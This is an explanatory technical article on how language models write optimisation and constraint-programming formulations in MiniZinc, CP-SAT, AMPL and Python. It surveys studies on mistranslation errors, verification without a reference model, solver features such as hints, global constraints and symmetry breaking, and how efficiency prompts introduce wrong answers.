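These failures are silent, and the repair process may even encourage them. An answer that puts every square in the corner has the right format and arrives instantly, so it would probably pass both tests between rounds, whereas a timeout would fail. A prompt can make such answers less likely by requiring the program to raise an error whenever its search ends without an answer.

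Wang and colleagues estimate that search bugs account for about 63% of GPT-5.3-Codex's wrong answers in plain Python and 29% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs more often returned nothing when they had no answer than GPT-5.3-Codex's did. If a problem also failed with the OR-Tools interface, the team attributed all its plain Python failures to mistranslation. They attributed the remaining failures to the search. This method is crude because one program can contain both kinds of error.

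### AMPL against Python

Modelling languages did better in a study at Kinaxis, a supply-chain software company. *DSL or Code?* (Ayoughi, Dewar and colleagues, 2026) compared Python code for Gurobi with AMPL, a long-established language for writing optimisation problems in a form close to algebra. The study used 60 published problems and six of Kinaxis's own. Four language models from OpenAI and Google attempted each problem five times under each of eight set-ups, producing 10,560 programs.

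The set-ups differed in the language used and in whether they included two optional steps. In "structuring", the language model first sorted the description into parameters, variables, constraints and objectives. In "refinement", it was given any error messages and could retry up to five times.

The authors conclude that AMPL is as reliable as Python and sometimes better. With both structuring and refinement, the two reasoning models in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, averaged 184.5 exact answers out of 300 in AMPL and 164.5 in Python. But structuring hurt the Python programs: only 212 of o4-mini's refined programs ran with it, compared with 278 without it. With refinement alone, Python averaged 196 exact answers, slightly more than AMPL's 184.5 with both steps. On the Kinaxis problems, AMPL with both steps and Python with refinement alone each averaged about 19 out of 30. Neither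 language has a clear lead when each uses the set-up that suits it.

MiniZinc may have fallen so far behind in CP-SynC-XL partly because of the prompts. Ayoughi and colleagues gave the language models AMPL's syntax rules and worked examples, whereas Wang and colleagues' MiniZinc prompt supplied the problem and the required formats. Unfamiliarity mattered in AMPL too. On the published problems, GPT-4o's first attempts from the unstructured description failed to compile in 105 of 300 cases, compared with one in Python. With structuring and refinement, the AMPL figure dropped to 4. Someone who prefers a modelling language because colleagues can read it can therefore remove much of the disadvantage with a page of syntax rules and a few retries.

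Retries fix syntax errors but not errors in meaning. With both steps, 284 of the 300 AMPL programs from each reasoning model ran and returned a solution, but only 203 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 166 of o4-mini's had the right value. These counts may still be too high, because the study compared only values. That check would count the plan that leaves task 5 uncovered at a cost of 3 as correct.

The study also recommends keeping the data in a separate file, so that the language model writes only the formulation. This is sensible for any program that will be rerun on new data, but the evidence that it improves accuracy is weak. The recommended AMPL set-up beat a version that wrote the data into Python code, but the comparable Python set-up with separate data did not consistently beat that version.

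### Testing a formulation without a reference

Outside benchmarks, users usually have no reference model, because if they had one they would not need another formulation. Recent work offers several ways to look for errors without one.

Some errors show up when the data change. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, alter the numbers in a problem and check whether the optimum responds as it must. For example, if the price of a shift rises, the cheapest plan cannot become cheaper. If no task needs cover, the cost must be zero, but a program that forces D on would still return 2. If the price of D rises to 1,000, the best cost should stay at 3, because the plan of A, B and C does not use D, but the program that forces D on would return 1,002.

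Other tests in their collection, or "battery", swap all the data of two interchangeable items, which should leave the optimum unchanged. Still others reduce a capacity to zero where this should make the problem impossible. Li and Hai prove that a correct formulation passes every test, as long as the tester has identified the role of each number, such as a cost or a capacity. A failed test therefore proves there is an error and shows which number is involved, but passing does not prove the formulation correct.

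The evaluation tested the battery on 6,947 faulty copies of 326 correct formulations, each copy with one deliberate error. The table shows the detection rates for some of these errors. The middle column gives the rates when the battery had access to a trusted declaration of the problem's structure, and the last column gives the rates when it had only the generated formulation and the roles of its numbers.

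| Deliberate error | With a trusted declaration | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise and minimise swapped | 100% | 100% |
| Inequality reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Limit typed in as a fixed number | 60.8% | 37.5% |
| Part of the objective missing | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Constraint missing | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| No error | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last column is the relevant one for most users, who won't have a trusted declaration because that is close to having a reference model. In that column, the battery detected none of the missing constraints, because it builds its tests only from the constraints it finds. Dropped rules were also the most common mistranslation in Wang and colleagues' audit.

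The battery avoids false alarms only if the roles are identified correctly. When a language model identified them, the battery flagged 155 of 562 formulations whose optimal value was right. Li and Hai examined all 155 and traced 77% to misidentified roles. The other 23% were faulty formulations that had reached the right value anyway, so comparing values would have missed their faults. A more cautious version of the battery raised only 13 such flags, but it also caught fewer of the wrong formulations, 15.9% instead of 27.6%.

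The battery is still worth running because it takes only about 25 solver calls and a fraction of a second on small problems. Its theory covers linear and mixed-integer formulations. Many CP-SynC-XL problems are puzzles with global constraints and few costs or capacities to vary, so the battery would have less to test on them.

A different approach is to ask a language model about specific plans, which is easier than judging a whole formulation. *VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver to produce the plans. For each constraint, the solver looks for one plan that satisfies it with room to spare, one that only just satisfies it, and one that breaks it while obeying the rest. The language model then uses the original description to judge whether each plan is allowed. In a timber storage example, a faulty formulation divided the warehouse capacity of 200,000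 by 10,000, which left room for only 20 units. The solver therefore produced a stock of 21 as a plan that broke the limit. The language model judged that 21 units would easily fit, which exposed the error.

To test the objective, the system hides one value from the best plan and asks the language model to work it out from the others. In the shift problem, it might reveal that the plan uses A, B and C and ask for the cost. It also hides every value and asks for the complete solution, which is much harder.

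The system writes up to ten programs and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements. Averaged over four benchmarks, this raised accuracy from 56.6% to 65.5% with GPT-4o and from 62.5% to 72.8% with DeepSeek-R1. When GPT-4o's program passed every query, it was correct 91.5% of the time, so passing them all is good evidence that the program is right. It is weaker evidence for DeepSeek-R1, whose figure was 78.5%, not much above its ordinary accuracy. Only 34.2% of GPT-4o's correct programs and 23.0% of DeepSeek-R1's passed every query, so a single failure is little evidence of an error with either model.

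The queries also come from the generated formulation, so no query targets a missing constraint. A plan built to test another constraint might break the missing one, and the language model might notice, but only by luck. The language model may also repeat its own misreading of the problem, for example by leaving the same costs out of the profit when it writes the program and again when it answers the query.

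Abdul Rahman and colleagues' second example of an error that passed may not be an error. A bus service needs 60, 70, 60, 50, 20 and 30 staff in a day's six four-hour periods, and everyone works two periods in a row. The program returned 150 staff, which is the correct minimum, although the authors say it ignored the eight-hour shifts. The 70 people on duty in the second period must have started in the first or second, the 50 in the fourth must have started in the third or fourth, and the 30 in the sixth must have started in the fifth or sixth. These groups do not overlap, so no plan can use fewer than 150 people. Starting 60, 10, 50, 0, 20 and 10 people in the six periods meets every requirement. Either a faulty formulation reached the right total by luck, or the formulation was sound and the benchmark's answer was wrong. Li and Hai found such mistakes in another benchmark, where 18 of 207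 published answers disagreed with the benchmark's own formulations.

Checking for missing rules requires a source other than the generated formulation. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models' knowledge of standard problems. In one example, GPT-4o-mini had to maximise the flow of water through a network of reservoirs. It left out the rule that water entering each intermediate reservoir must also leave it, which the description did not mention. It included the rule when the prompt told it to formulate the task as a "maximum flow" problem.

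Their system checks a formulation in two ways. To check the structure, one language model lists the problem type and expected constraints from the description, another does the same from the finished formulation, and a third compares the two lists. To check the solution, one language model explains the solver's answer in ordinary words and another looks for absurdities, such as more water leaving a reservoir than entering it. A final step uses the comments to revise the formulation.

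With GPT-4o-mini, the full system solved 64.3% of problems across five benchmarks, compared with 32.7% for a plain prompt. On the industrial problems in IndustryOR, it solved 45%. This fell to 29% without the structure check, which compares the lists of constraints, and to 41% without the solution check.

The direct test of the checks is less convincing. Liu and colleagues took 30 correct formulations, made 270 faulty ones, and report precision between 83% and 93%. If precision means the share of rejected formulations that were faulty, a checker that rejected all 300 would score 90%. Relying on standard problem types is also risky, because it led GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 to send the travelling purchaser to every town. To avoid this, the system also lists each problem's special requirements, but a language model has to spot those in the description too.

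Simply asking a strong language model whether a formulation is correct works fairly well. Li and Hai had DeepSeek-V4-flash judge each formulation five times and took the majority verdict. This caught 93.2% of the faulty formulations and wrongly rejected 11.7% of the correct ones. However, the faults were deliberate changes to correct formulations, which a language model may find easier to see than its own misreading of the description. When DeepSeek-V4-flash judged formulations written by another language model, using a single vote, it rejected 35.6% of those with the right optimal value.

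Someone who knows the problem can test for missing rules more directly by reversing the value-fixing checker. They list every rule in the description and, for each one, write a small plan that breaks only that rule. They then fix each plan's values in the generated formulation and run the solver, which should report INFEASIBLE. Li and Hai mention VRPCoder, a system that tests vehicle-routing programs with such plans.

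The shift problem needs only six such plans, because each pair of shifts leaves exactly one task uncovered:

| Plan | Only uncovered task |
|---|---|
| B and D | 1 |
| B and C | 2 |
| C and D | 3 |
| A and C | 4 |
| A and D | 5 |
| A and B | 6 |

If the language model left out task 5, the solver will accept A and D, regardless of which plan it would have returned by itself. The test also includes two valid plans. The formulation should accept A, B and C at a cost of 3, and A, B and D at a cost of 4. If it requires D, it will reject the first plan, and if it has the wrong cost for D, it will report the wrong total for the second.

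## Asking for speed through the solver's own features

A formulation that passes these tests can serve as the baseline model, the plain version that the user compares all faster versions with. The user can then ask the language model to speed up the baseline with the solver's native features. Some of these features affect only how the solver searches, while others change which answers it may return.

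| Native feature | What it does | When it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Search strategy or hint | Changes the order in which the solver tries values | Always, if the search is complete and has enough time |
| Global constraint | Restates a rule in a form the solver handles well | If it allows exactly the same answers as the rule it replaces |
| Implied constraint | States a fact that follows from the existing rules | If every feasible answer satisfies it |
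| Symmetry breaking | Removes all but one of several interchangeable answers | If every answer it removes has an equally good counterpart that remains |
| Objective bound | Limits the costs that the solver considers | If a proof or a known plan supports the bound |

A complete search is one that, given enough time, finds a solution if one exists or proves that none does.

### Search order

When propagation gets stuck, the solver has to pick a variable and try a value for it. A program can influence both choices. In the shift problem, the MiniZinc line would be:

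```
solve :: int_search(x, first_fail, indomain_max, complete) minimize cost;
```

According to MiniZinc's *Annotations*, `first_fail` picks the variable with the fewest values left, and `indomain_max` tries the largest value first, which here means buying a shift before trying to do without it. The CP-SAT equivalent is:

```python
model.add_decision_strategy(list(x.values()),
    cp_model.CHOOSE_MIN_DOMAIN_SIZE, cp_model.SELECT_MAX_VALUE)
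```

Neither line can remove an answer, because the solver still explores both branches, whichever it tries first. According to MiniZinc's handbook, when a choice fails, the solver undoes it, rules out that value and continues.

The order can still greatly affect the running time. In one MiniZinc example, the solver arranges the numbers 1 to 10 so that the gaps between neighbours are all different. It found every solution in 35,245 steps when it branched on which number goes in each position, compared with 126,031 when it branched on the position of each number.

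It is hard to predict which order will be faster. *Parameters* recommends leaving CP-SAT's search strategy alone, because the solver probably learns a better one as it runs. In the guide's graph-colouring test, a manual strategy helped a bad formulation but made an improved one slower. Google's *ortools.sat.python.cp_model*, the reference for the Python interface, also warns that the strategies in a program must together cover all the variables, or the call to the solver will fail.

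Some settings that look like search guidance make the search incomplete. CP-SAT's `use_lns_only` runs only methods that improve an existing solution by changing part of it, and these methods cannot prove that a solution is optimal. MiniZinc's `relax_and_reconstruct` fixes a random part of the previous solution each time the search restarts. A request for a better search order should rule out both settings.

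### Hints and forced values

According to CPMpy's documentation, OR-Tools tries a hinted value first if it can, and the hints need not satisfy all the constraints. The hint to buy D in the shift problem, now written `model.add_hint(x["D"], 1)`, therefore wastes only a few steps. The solver may start with a plan that includes D and costs 4, but it then looks for a cheaper one, switches D off and reports 3 as the optimal cost.

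Forcing D on with `model.add(x["D"] == 1)` gives 4 instead. CP-SAT also has a setting that turns every hint into a forced value:

```python
solver.parameters.fix_variables_to_their_hinted_value = True
```

*Parameters* recommends turning this on temporarily to check that hints are feasible. The hint for D passes the check, since valid plans with D exist. But if the line stays in the program, the solver will return 4 and report it as optimal.

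Forcing a value is safe only if at least one best answer contains it. Forcing A on would do no harm in the shift problem, because the cheapest plan includes A, but a programmer rarely knows this before solving the problem. Forcing a value is easier to justify when any valid answer will do. Wang and colleagues describe a program written by GPT-5.3-Codex that had to find a knight's tour, a route that visits every square of a chessboard once and returns to the start. The program built a tour with a rule of thumb, then forced CP-SAT to follow it. The tour already satisfied every rule, so the solver had little to do except confirm it. The share of correct answers rose from 6.7% to 56.7%.

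A hint is most useful when it gives a complete, feasible plan, because the solver can then discard every branch that cannot beat that plan. CP-SAT may take a long time to complete a partial hint. It also simplifies the model before searching, which can remove the hinted plan and keep an equivalent one. The setting `keep_all_feasible_solutions_in_presolve` prevents this but may slow the solver down.

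In practice, hints from language models have done little for speed. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 58 of the CP-SAT programs written with the efficiency prompt computed a candidate answer and gave it to the solver as a hint or as forced values. The median speed for each language model was between 0.96 and 1.02 times that of the plain version. Average correctness rose by between 0.9 and 6.1 percentage points.

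### Global constraints

Suppose three guests need different seats, and each can take only seat 1 or seat 2. If the program states the rule pair by pair, no single rule exposes the problem, because any two guests can be seated. A global constraint covers all three at once:

```python
model.add_all_different(seats)
```

The solver can now see that three guests need three different values and only two exist, so it can reject the case without searching.

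The global constraint has to mean the same as the rule it replaces. The shift problem requires at least one shift for each task, which CP-SAT can express with `add_bool_or`. A similar command, `add_exactly_one`, would make the problem impossible. If A is on, tasks 1, 2 and 3 force C, D and B off, and no shift covers task 4. If A is off, the same tasks force C, D and B on, and both B and D cover task 4, when only one may.

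The constraint for routes has a less obvious condition. `add_circuit` takes a list of possible journeys between places and requires the chosen ones to form a single loop. According to Google's reference, a place can stay off the route only if the list contains a journey from that place to itself. GPT-5.3-Codex's travelling purchaser program sent the buyer to every town because it listed only journeys between different towns. One extra line for each town would have fixed this part of the program:

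```python
arcs.append((i, i, skip[i]))   # town i may stay off the route
```

The model made this mistake with the plain prompt, so global constraints need checking even when the prompt doesn't ask for speed. A good test is a small case in which the best route leaves out a town.

### Implied constraints

An implied constraint gives the solver a fact that it might otherwise have to find by searching. MiniZinc's handbook gives the example of a magic series, a list in which the entry at each position, counting from 0, is the number of times that position's number appears in the list. In the series 1, 2, 1, 0, the number 0 appears once, 1 appears twice, 2 appears once and 3 never appears. In a series of 16 numbers, the entries must add up to 16, because together they count every entry. Multiplying each entry by its position and adding up the results must also give 16. Adding these two facts to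 the model reduced the number of dead ends in the search from 117 to 14.

In the shift problem, any two shifts leave a task uncovered, so every valid plan contains at least three:

```
constraint redundant_constraint(sum(x) >= 3);
```

A solver can check this claim. The user takes the baseline model, drops the objective, and adds the opposite of the new constraint, which here is a limit of two shifts. If the solver reports INFEASIBLE, no valid plan breaks the new constraint, so adding it is safe. The proof holds only for that instance's data, and on a large problem the solver may run out of time before finding a proof.

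A limit of at most three shifts would fail this test, because buying all four is a valid plan. The limit keeps the cheapest plan, but it is not an implied constraint, so justifying it would require a separate argument about cost.

### Symmetry breaking

Symmetry breaking deliberately removes valid answers that duplicate others. If two vans are identical, the solver can waste time on plans that differ only in which van takes which route. A constraint that puts the vans in a fixed order removes these duplicates. MiniZinc's handbook lists other common cases, such as staff with the same skills and bins with the same capacity.

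The shift problem has a symmetry that is easy to miss. Its six constraints say that at least one shift in every possible pair must be on, so they treat all four shifts alike. A, B and C also have the same cost, which makes them interchangeable:

```
constraint symmetry_breaking_constraint(x[A] >= x[B] /\ x[B] >= x[C]);
```

This means the manager can buy B only with A, and C only with B. The cheapest plan still costs 3. But a language model might put D at the front of the chain because the constraints treat the four shifts alike, without accounting for D's price. The manager could then buy A only with D, and the cheapest plan would cost 4.

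The correct version can also fail on new data. If task 2 no longer needs cover, B and C are enough, at a cost of 2. The constraint rules out this plan because the plan doesn't contain A, so the solver returns a cost of 3. The program therefore needs to check any symmetry that depends on the data each time it runs.

Two symmetry-breaking constraints can also conflict even if each is safe alone. With two identical vans, a program could require the first van to carry at least as many parcels as the second, or to drive no further than the second. Requiring both rules out every plan in which the fuller van drives further. MiniZinc's handbook recommends lexicographic constraints, which compare two arrangements of the variables entry by entry, the way a dictionary orders words. A program can safely combine several of them if the first arrangement is the same in each.

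### Bounds

A bound on the objective can save the solver a long proof. The linear relaxation of the shift problem shows that no plan costs less than 2.5, so `model.add(cost >= 3)` is safe. A limit of `cost <= 4` is also safe, because A, B and D form a valid plan that costs 4.

If a limit on the maximum cost is too low, the solver finds no plan and reports INFEASIBLE, which at least alerts the user. A minimum that is too high does more damage because the solver reports a wrong answer as optimal. With `cost >= 4`, it rejects the plan that costs 3 and returns one that costs 4. (For a problem that maximises profit, the two cases are reversed.) A language model that proposes a minimum cost should therefore have to give the source of the number.

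Bounds on single variables need the same care. In another example from MiniZinc, a customer buys four items whose prices have a sum and a product of $7.11. With no bounds on the prices, the solver found no solution, because its default limits were too small for the products it had to calculate. Limiting each price to between 1 and 711 cents fixed this. These bounds are safe because the prices are positive and add up to 711 cents. A reasonable-looking limit of 300 cents would remove the answer, because one item costs $3.16.

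### What happened when language models used these features

Wang and colleagues recorded which features appeared in each program written with the efficiency prompt, and compared that program with the plain version for the same problem. The table gives their results for GPT-5.3-Codex in MiniZinc, with percentages converted into numbers of problems. A problem "regressed" or "improved" if its share of correct answers fell or rose by at least 5 percentage points. The speed-up is the median across problems, measured only on instances that both versions solved correctly.

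| Feature in the faster version | Problems | Speed-up | Regressed | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `circuit` or `subcircuit` | 5 | 5.54× | 0 | 1 |
| `all_different` | 33 | 1.40× | 3 | 9 |
| `first_fail` search order | 69 | 1.21× | 9 | 11 |
| Implied constraints | 75 | 1.18× | 12 | 15 |
| `cumulative` (limit on a shared resource) | 4 | 1.23× | 1 | 0 |
| Lexicographic or value-precedence constraints | 21 | 1.08× | 7 | 3 |
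| `smallest` or `largest` search order | 8 | 1.42× | 5 | 0 |

The global constraints for loops and for different values have the best records. But the figure of 5.54 comes from only five problems, and it doesn't isolate the effect of `circuit`, because the faster programs usually contained other changes and the comparison doesn't exclude cases where the plain version already used the same constraint. Small differences in speed may also be noise, since the team ran up to 100 solver processes at once on machines with 64 hardware threads.

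Gemini 3.1 Pro's results with `circuit` look very different when counted by problem than by instance. The model used the constraint on seven problems, with a median speed-up of 1.46. But 83.5% of the individual instances took at least 25% longer than before. The median counts each problem once, so the slow instances probably came from a few problems with many instances each.

Value-precedence constraints did badly for all three language models. Programs that used them regressed on 33% of 21 problems for GPT-5.3-Codex, 36% of 11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 46% of 13 for DeepSeek-V3.2. These samples are small, but the result is consistent with how symmetry breaking works. The constraints require value 1 to appear before value 2, value 2 before value 3, and so on, which is safe only if the values are interchangeable. If staff members have different wages or skills, for example, such a constraint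 can easily remove the best rota.

In CP-SAT's Python interface, native features made almost no difference to speed. GPT-5.3-Codex added a search strategy on 71 problems and symmetry breaking on 32, and the median speed-up was 1.00 in both cases. With a search strategy, 6.9% of instances were markedly slower and only 2.9% markedly faster, which supports the advice in *Parameters* to keep the default. CP-SAT looks for symmetries itself before searching, so symmetry breaking added by a language model may only repeat work the solver already does.

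The same features did much worse in DeepSeek-V3.2's programs:

| Feature | GPT-5.3-Codex: regressed | DeepSeek-V3.2: regressed |
|---|---|---|
| `first_fail` (MiniZinc) | 13% of 69 problems | 25% of 20 |
| Implied constraints (MiniZinc) | 16% of 75 | 32% of 50 |
| Search strategy (CP-SAT) | 8.5% of 71 | 35% of 20 |
| Symmetry breaking (CP-SAT) | 3% of 32 | 27% of 63 |

DeepSeek-V3.2's programs with `first_fail` were also slower than its plain ones, running at a median of 0.88 times the original speed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the features are sound but that DeepSeek-V3.2 applies them to the wrong variables.

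That may be true of some programs, but another of their figures suggests a broader problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 set the number of parallel workers in 64 of its CP-SAT programs, and 27% of those regressed. The number of workers can affect search time but not which answers are valid. Nearly two-thirds of the model's programs had this setting, so 27% is probably close to the regression rate for all its CP-SAT programs with the efficiency prompt. Most of the other features may therefore have high regression rates only because they appeared in programs that were often faulty anyway.

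### Whether a search order can lose answers

Most surprisingly, GPT-5.3-Codex regressed on five of eight problems with the `smallest` and `largest` search orders, by an average of 22.5 points across all eight. Wang and colleagues describe these as value selectors and argue that a badly chosen value order cuts off the valid answers.

A complete search cannot lose answers this way, because the solver returns to the untried values after a failure. The description also doesn't match MiniZinc's documentation, which lists `smallest` and `largest` as rules for choosing the next variable, based on the smallest or largest value each variable could still take. The rules for choosing a value have names such as `indomain_min`.

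Time-outs could explain the drop, because a poor search order can push a search past the 256-second limit. The median speed-up of 1.42 doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the instances that both versions solved. An order that speeds up some instances but makes others time out would produce both the drop and the median speed-up.

Other changes in the same programs could also explain it. Three-quarters of the MiniZinc programs GPT-5.3-Codex wrote with the efficiency prompt also contained implied constraints, and about as many had tighter bounds on their variables. Either can remove valid answers if the language model gets it wrong. For example, the bus-driver program that fixed the number of shifts at a lower bound also used `first_fail`, so it presumably counts as one of that feature's nine regressions, although the bound caused the harm.

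The results for random seeds are further evidence that the features in these tables are not always the cause. A seed only changes the solver's random choices, yet the three CP-SAT programs in which GPT-5.3-Codex set one lost an average of 31.5 points. Only one of the three regressed, so it must have lost nearly all its correct answers. An unlucky seed might cause a few time-outs but is unlikely to make almost every instance fail, so some other edit was probably responsible.

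Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the lost answers in the eight `smallest` and `largest` problems were time-outs and how many were wrong. A user who sees a similar drop can find out which occurred by deleting the search order and rerunning the failed instances. If the solver then finds the missing answers, the search order had made it too slow for the time limit. If it still returns a wrong answer, or reports INFEASIBLE for a problem that has a solution, the error is elsewhere in the program.

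### Wording the request

These results suggest asking for global constraints first, and leaving CP-SAT's search strategy at its default. In MiniZinc, `first_fail` is worth trying because it can slow a complete search but cannot make its answer wrong. A request for a faster version could read:

> Keep the existing variables, constraints and objective, but replace a group of constraints with a global constraint where the two are exactly equivalent. Pass any candidate answer as a hint, never as an equality. Label every implied constraint, symmetry-breaking constraint and bound, and explain beside it why it cannot remove the best answer.

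The explanations give a reviewer something specific to check, although a language model can write a convincing argument for a false claim. The labels allow a more reliable test. MiniZinc's `redundant_constraint` and `symmetry_breaking_constraint` wrappers let a user switch off all the constraints of each kind with a single flag:

```
mzn_ignore_redundant_constraints=true
mzn_ignore_symmetry_breaking_constraints=true
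```

In Python, an ordinary `if` statement around the added constraints does the same job. The user then solves several small instances with and without those constraints. If the best cost is 4 with them and 3 without them, either one of them has removed the best plan or the language model has labelled a real rule as redundant, in which case the plan that costs 3 breaks that rule. The instances should vary the data that the symmetries depend on, such as prices and skills, because a constraint that is safe when two workers earn the same may be wrong if their pay differs.

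## How hand-written speed-ups break a correct program

On average, asking for speed makes little difference. Wang and colleagues report median speed-ups between 1.03 and 1.12 for programs written with the efficiency prompt instead of the plain one. At 1.12, a search that took a minute takes about 54 seconds. A few programs improved a lot, however, and a few almost stopped working. The team traced the failures to six patterns in the code.

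### What the efficiency prompt changed

Most of the extra speed came from MiniZinc. In plain Python and with the OR-Tools interface, the median speed-up was about 1.0 for every language model. Counting even tiny slowdowns, between 40% and 63% of the instances that both versions solved correctly ran slower in the version meant to be faster. Ordinary variation in running times would make about half the instances slower even if the prompt had no effect, so these percentages are mostly further evidence that running times changed little.

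The effect on correctness is easier to see. The table shows the shares of all instances on which each program returned correct and wrong answers.

| Language model | Method | Correct: plain | Correct: efficiency | Wrong: plain | Wrong: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Plain Python | 63.4% | 63.0% | 14.7% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OR-Tools interface | 70.2% | 71.1% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
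| GPT-5.3-Codex | MiniZinc | 52.2% | 54.1% | 4.3% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain Python | 60.6% | 64.0% | 10.2% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OR-Tools interface | 71.6% | 72.2% | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | MiniZinc | 54.4% | 50.8% | 4.4% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Plain Python | 29.1% | 29.5% | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | OR-Tools interface | 43.9% | 36.5% | 8.4% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | MiniZinc | 30.0% | 26.9% | 3.8% | 5.4% |

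Wrong answers became more common in eight of the nine rows, including several where correct answers also increased. DeepSeek-V3.2 did worst. Its wrong answers doubled with the OR-Tools interface. In plain Python, the share of instances it answered rose by nine percentage points, but nearly all the extra answers were wrong.

The small changes for the other two language models are less certain. If every problem counts equally, GPT-5.3-Codex gains 1.2 points in plain Python, 1.7 with the OR-Tools interface and 2.2 in MiniZinc. If every instance counts equally, as in the table, it loses slightly in plain Python. Each language model wrote only one program per problem and prompt, so a single program that goes from always right to always wrong lowers the per-problem average by a full point. DeepSeek-V3.2's per-problem average falls by 6.6 points with the OR-Tools interface, which is harder to attribute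 to chance failures in one or two programs.

Asking for speed can also help. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports that one extra line, "Optimize the time complexity of your algorithm", substantially reduced the number of failed Java solutions on a set of 200 programming problems. The language model has to supply the algorithm for those problems anyway, and a better one may be all the task needs, whereas CP-SAT already supplies the search.

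The wording of the prompt matters too. In their efficiency prompt for Python, Wang and colleagues told the language models to avoid exhaustive search as the main approach and to use random restarts where useful. A program that follows this advice may well be unable to prove that its answer is the best. Asking for a faster program that is still exact might get better results.

### Six patterns in the code

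To find out why some programs got worse, Wang and colleagues compared the two versions line by line, labelled six recurring patterns A to F, and wrote a script that searches the code for signs of each. The table combines their results for the three language models, again counting a change of at least 5 points in correct answers as a regression or an improvement.

| Pattern | Method | Programs | Average change | Regressed | Improved |
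|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unproved bounds | OR-Tools interface | 40 (13.5%) | −1.9 points | 5 | 8 |
| B: weaker rewrites | OR-Tools interface | 12 (4.0%) | +2.2 | 4 | 3 |
| C: seeded candidates | OR-Tools interface | 58 (19.5%) | +3.1 | 6 | 11 |
| D: lost completeness | Plain Python | 48 (16.2%) | 0.0 | 7 | 8 |
| E: assumed optimum | MiniZinc | 2 (0.7%) | −33.4 | 1 | 0 |
| F: excess machinery | MiniZinc | 80 (29.1%) | +0.8 | 18 | 20 |

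### A: unproved bounds

The paper's main example of an unproved bound is a printing problem. A printer needs a certain number of copies of each design. Each template has a fixed number of slots for designs, and one pressing prints everything on a template once. The aim is to use as few pressings as possible.

GPT-5.3-Codex's plain program gave this objective to CP-SAT. Its faster program guessed a total number of pressings, asked CP-SAT whether that total was possible, and narrowed the range by binary search. For each guess, it also limited the number of copies of a design that any one template could produce:

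```python
excess = S * P - D
zub = max(0, min(S * P, d[i] + excess))
```

Here `S` is the number of slots, `P` is the guessed total, `D` is the total demand and `d[i]` is the demand for design `i`. The share of correct answers fell from 1.00 to 0.43. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the limit, which they say fails when one design has to take most of the surplus.

That explanation is doubtful. Suppose a template has 4 slots and the guess is 25 pressings, which makes 100 copies. If the printer needs 50 copies of one design and 30 of another, the surplus is 20 and the limit for the first design is 70. Printing 71 would leave only 29 for the second design, one too few. The same arithmetic works for any numbers, so the limit cannot remove a valid plan as long as the printer must meet every demand in full. The binary search may be at fault, since it works only if every total above a possible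 one is also possible. Or the program may have run out of time, because it solves several problems instead of one.

EvoCut, a system described in *LLM-Guided Evolution of Symbolic Acceleration Inequality Families for MILP* (2025), provides clearer examples of false bounds. It uses language models to propose extra constraints meant to make MIP formulations faster. EvoCut tests whether each proposal keeps the recorded best solutions of some sample instances, but this does not prove the proposal valid. In *FLARE*, Robbins, Lawless and colleagues (2026) had a language model try to prove the 43 proposals valid for all possible data, with a computer checking each proof. Five turned out to be invalid.

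One of the five forbids a travelling salesman from going from one city to another and straight back. This excludes no valid tour of three or more cities, but with two cities it excludes the only tour. Two others also fail only on very small cases. The last two apply to a puzzle about covering a grid with rectangular tiles and change which answers count as optimal. All five had passed EvoCut's tests on sample instances.

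In the study by Wang and colleagues, programs with pattern A gained 2.8 points on average for GPT-5.3-Codex and 2.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but lost 6.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The team attributes this to the bounds stated in the models' comments, which are usually true for GPT-5.3-Codex and more often wishful for DeepSeek-V3.2. A reviewer can't tell a true bound from a wishful one by the comment alone. Two warning signs are the words "tight bound" or "dominance" with no derivation beside them, and a loop of yes-or-no questions where the program used to call `Minimize`.

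### B: weaker rewrites

Some rewrites keep exactly the same answers and still slow the solver down. A common example involves rules that apply only under a condition. In a route, town $j$ must come later than town $i$ if the traveller goes directly from $i$ to $j$. CP-SAT has a command for such rules, `OnlyEnforceIf`. Textbooks on MIP often use a large constant $M$ instead:

$$
u_j \ge u_i + 1 - M(1 - x_{ij})
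$$

Here $u_i$ is the position of town $i$ in the route, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the traveller goes directly from $i$ to $j$. When $x_{ij}$ is 0, subtracting $M$ ensures that the rule has no effect. In the fuel problem based on the game Mario, one program replaced `OnlyEnforceIf` with this formula, which gives CP-SAT less information to use.

The size of $M$ matters as well. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, take a variable $x$ between 0 and 6 that must be at most 2 when a switch $z$ is on. Both of these constraints express the rule correctly:

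$$
x \le 2 + 8(1 - z) \qquad\qquad x \le 2 + 4(1 - z)
$$

The two constraints allow the same answers when $z$ is 0 or 1. But a solver that computes bounds from the linear relaxation also allows fractional values of $z$. At $z = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the first constraint lets $x$ reach 6, so it doesn't restrict $x$, while the second limits $x$ to 4.

A smaller formulation can take longer to solve than a larger one. Li and colleagues used Gurobi to compare programs from 11 language models with expert formulations of the same tasks. Of the correct programs that had fewer variables and constraints than the expert version, 57% took longer to solve.

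The other case from Wang and colleagues is the puzzle involving queens and a knight's path. The plain program had a variable for each step of the path. The version meant to be faster used `AddCircuit` over every square of the board, with a loop from each unused square to itself. It ran out of time by instance 38, whereas the plain program solved instances up to number 52 in 14 seconds or less.

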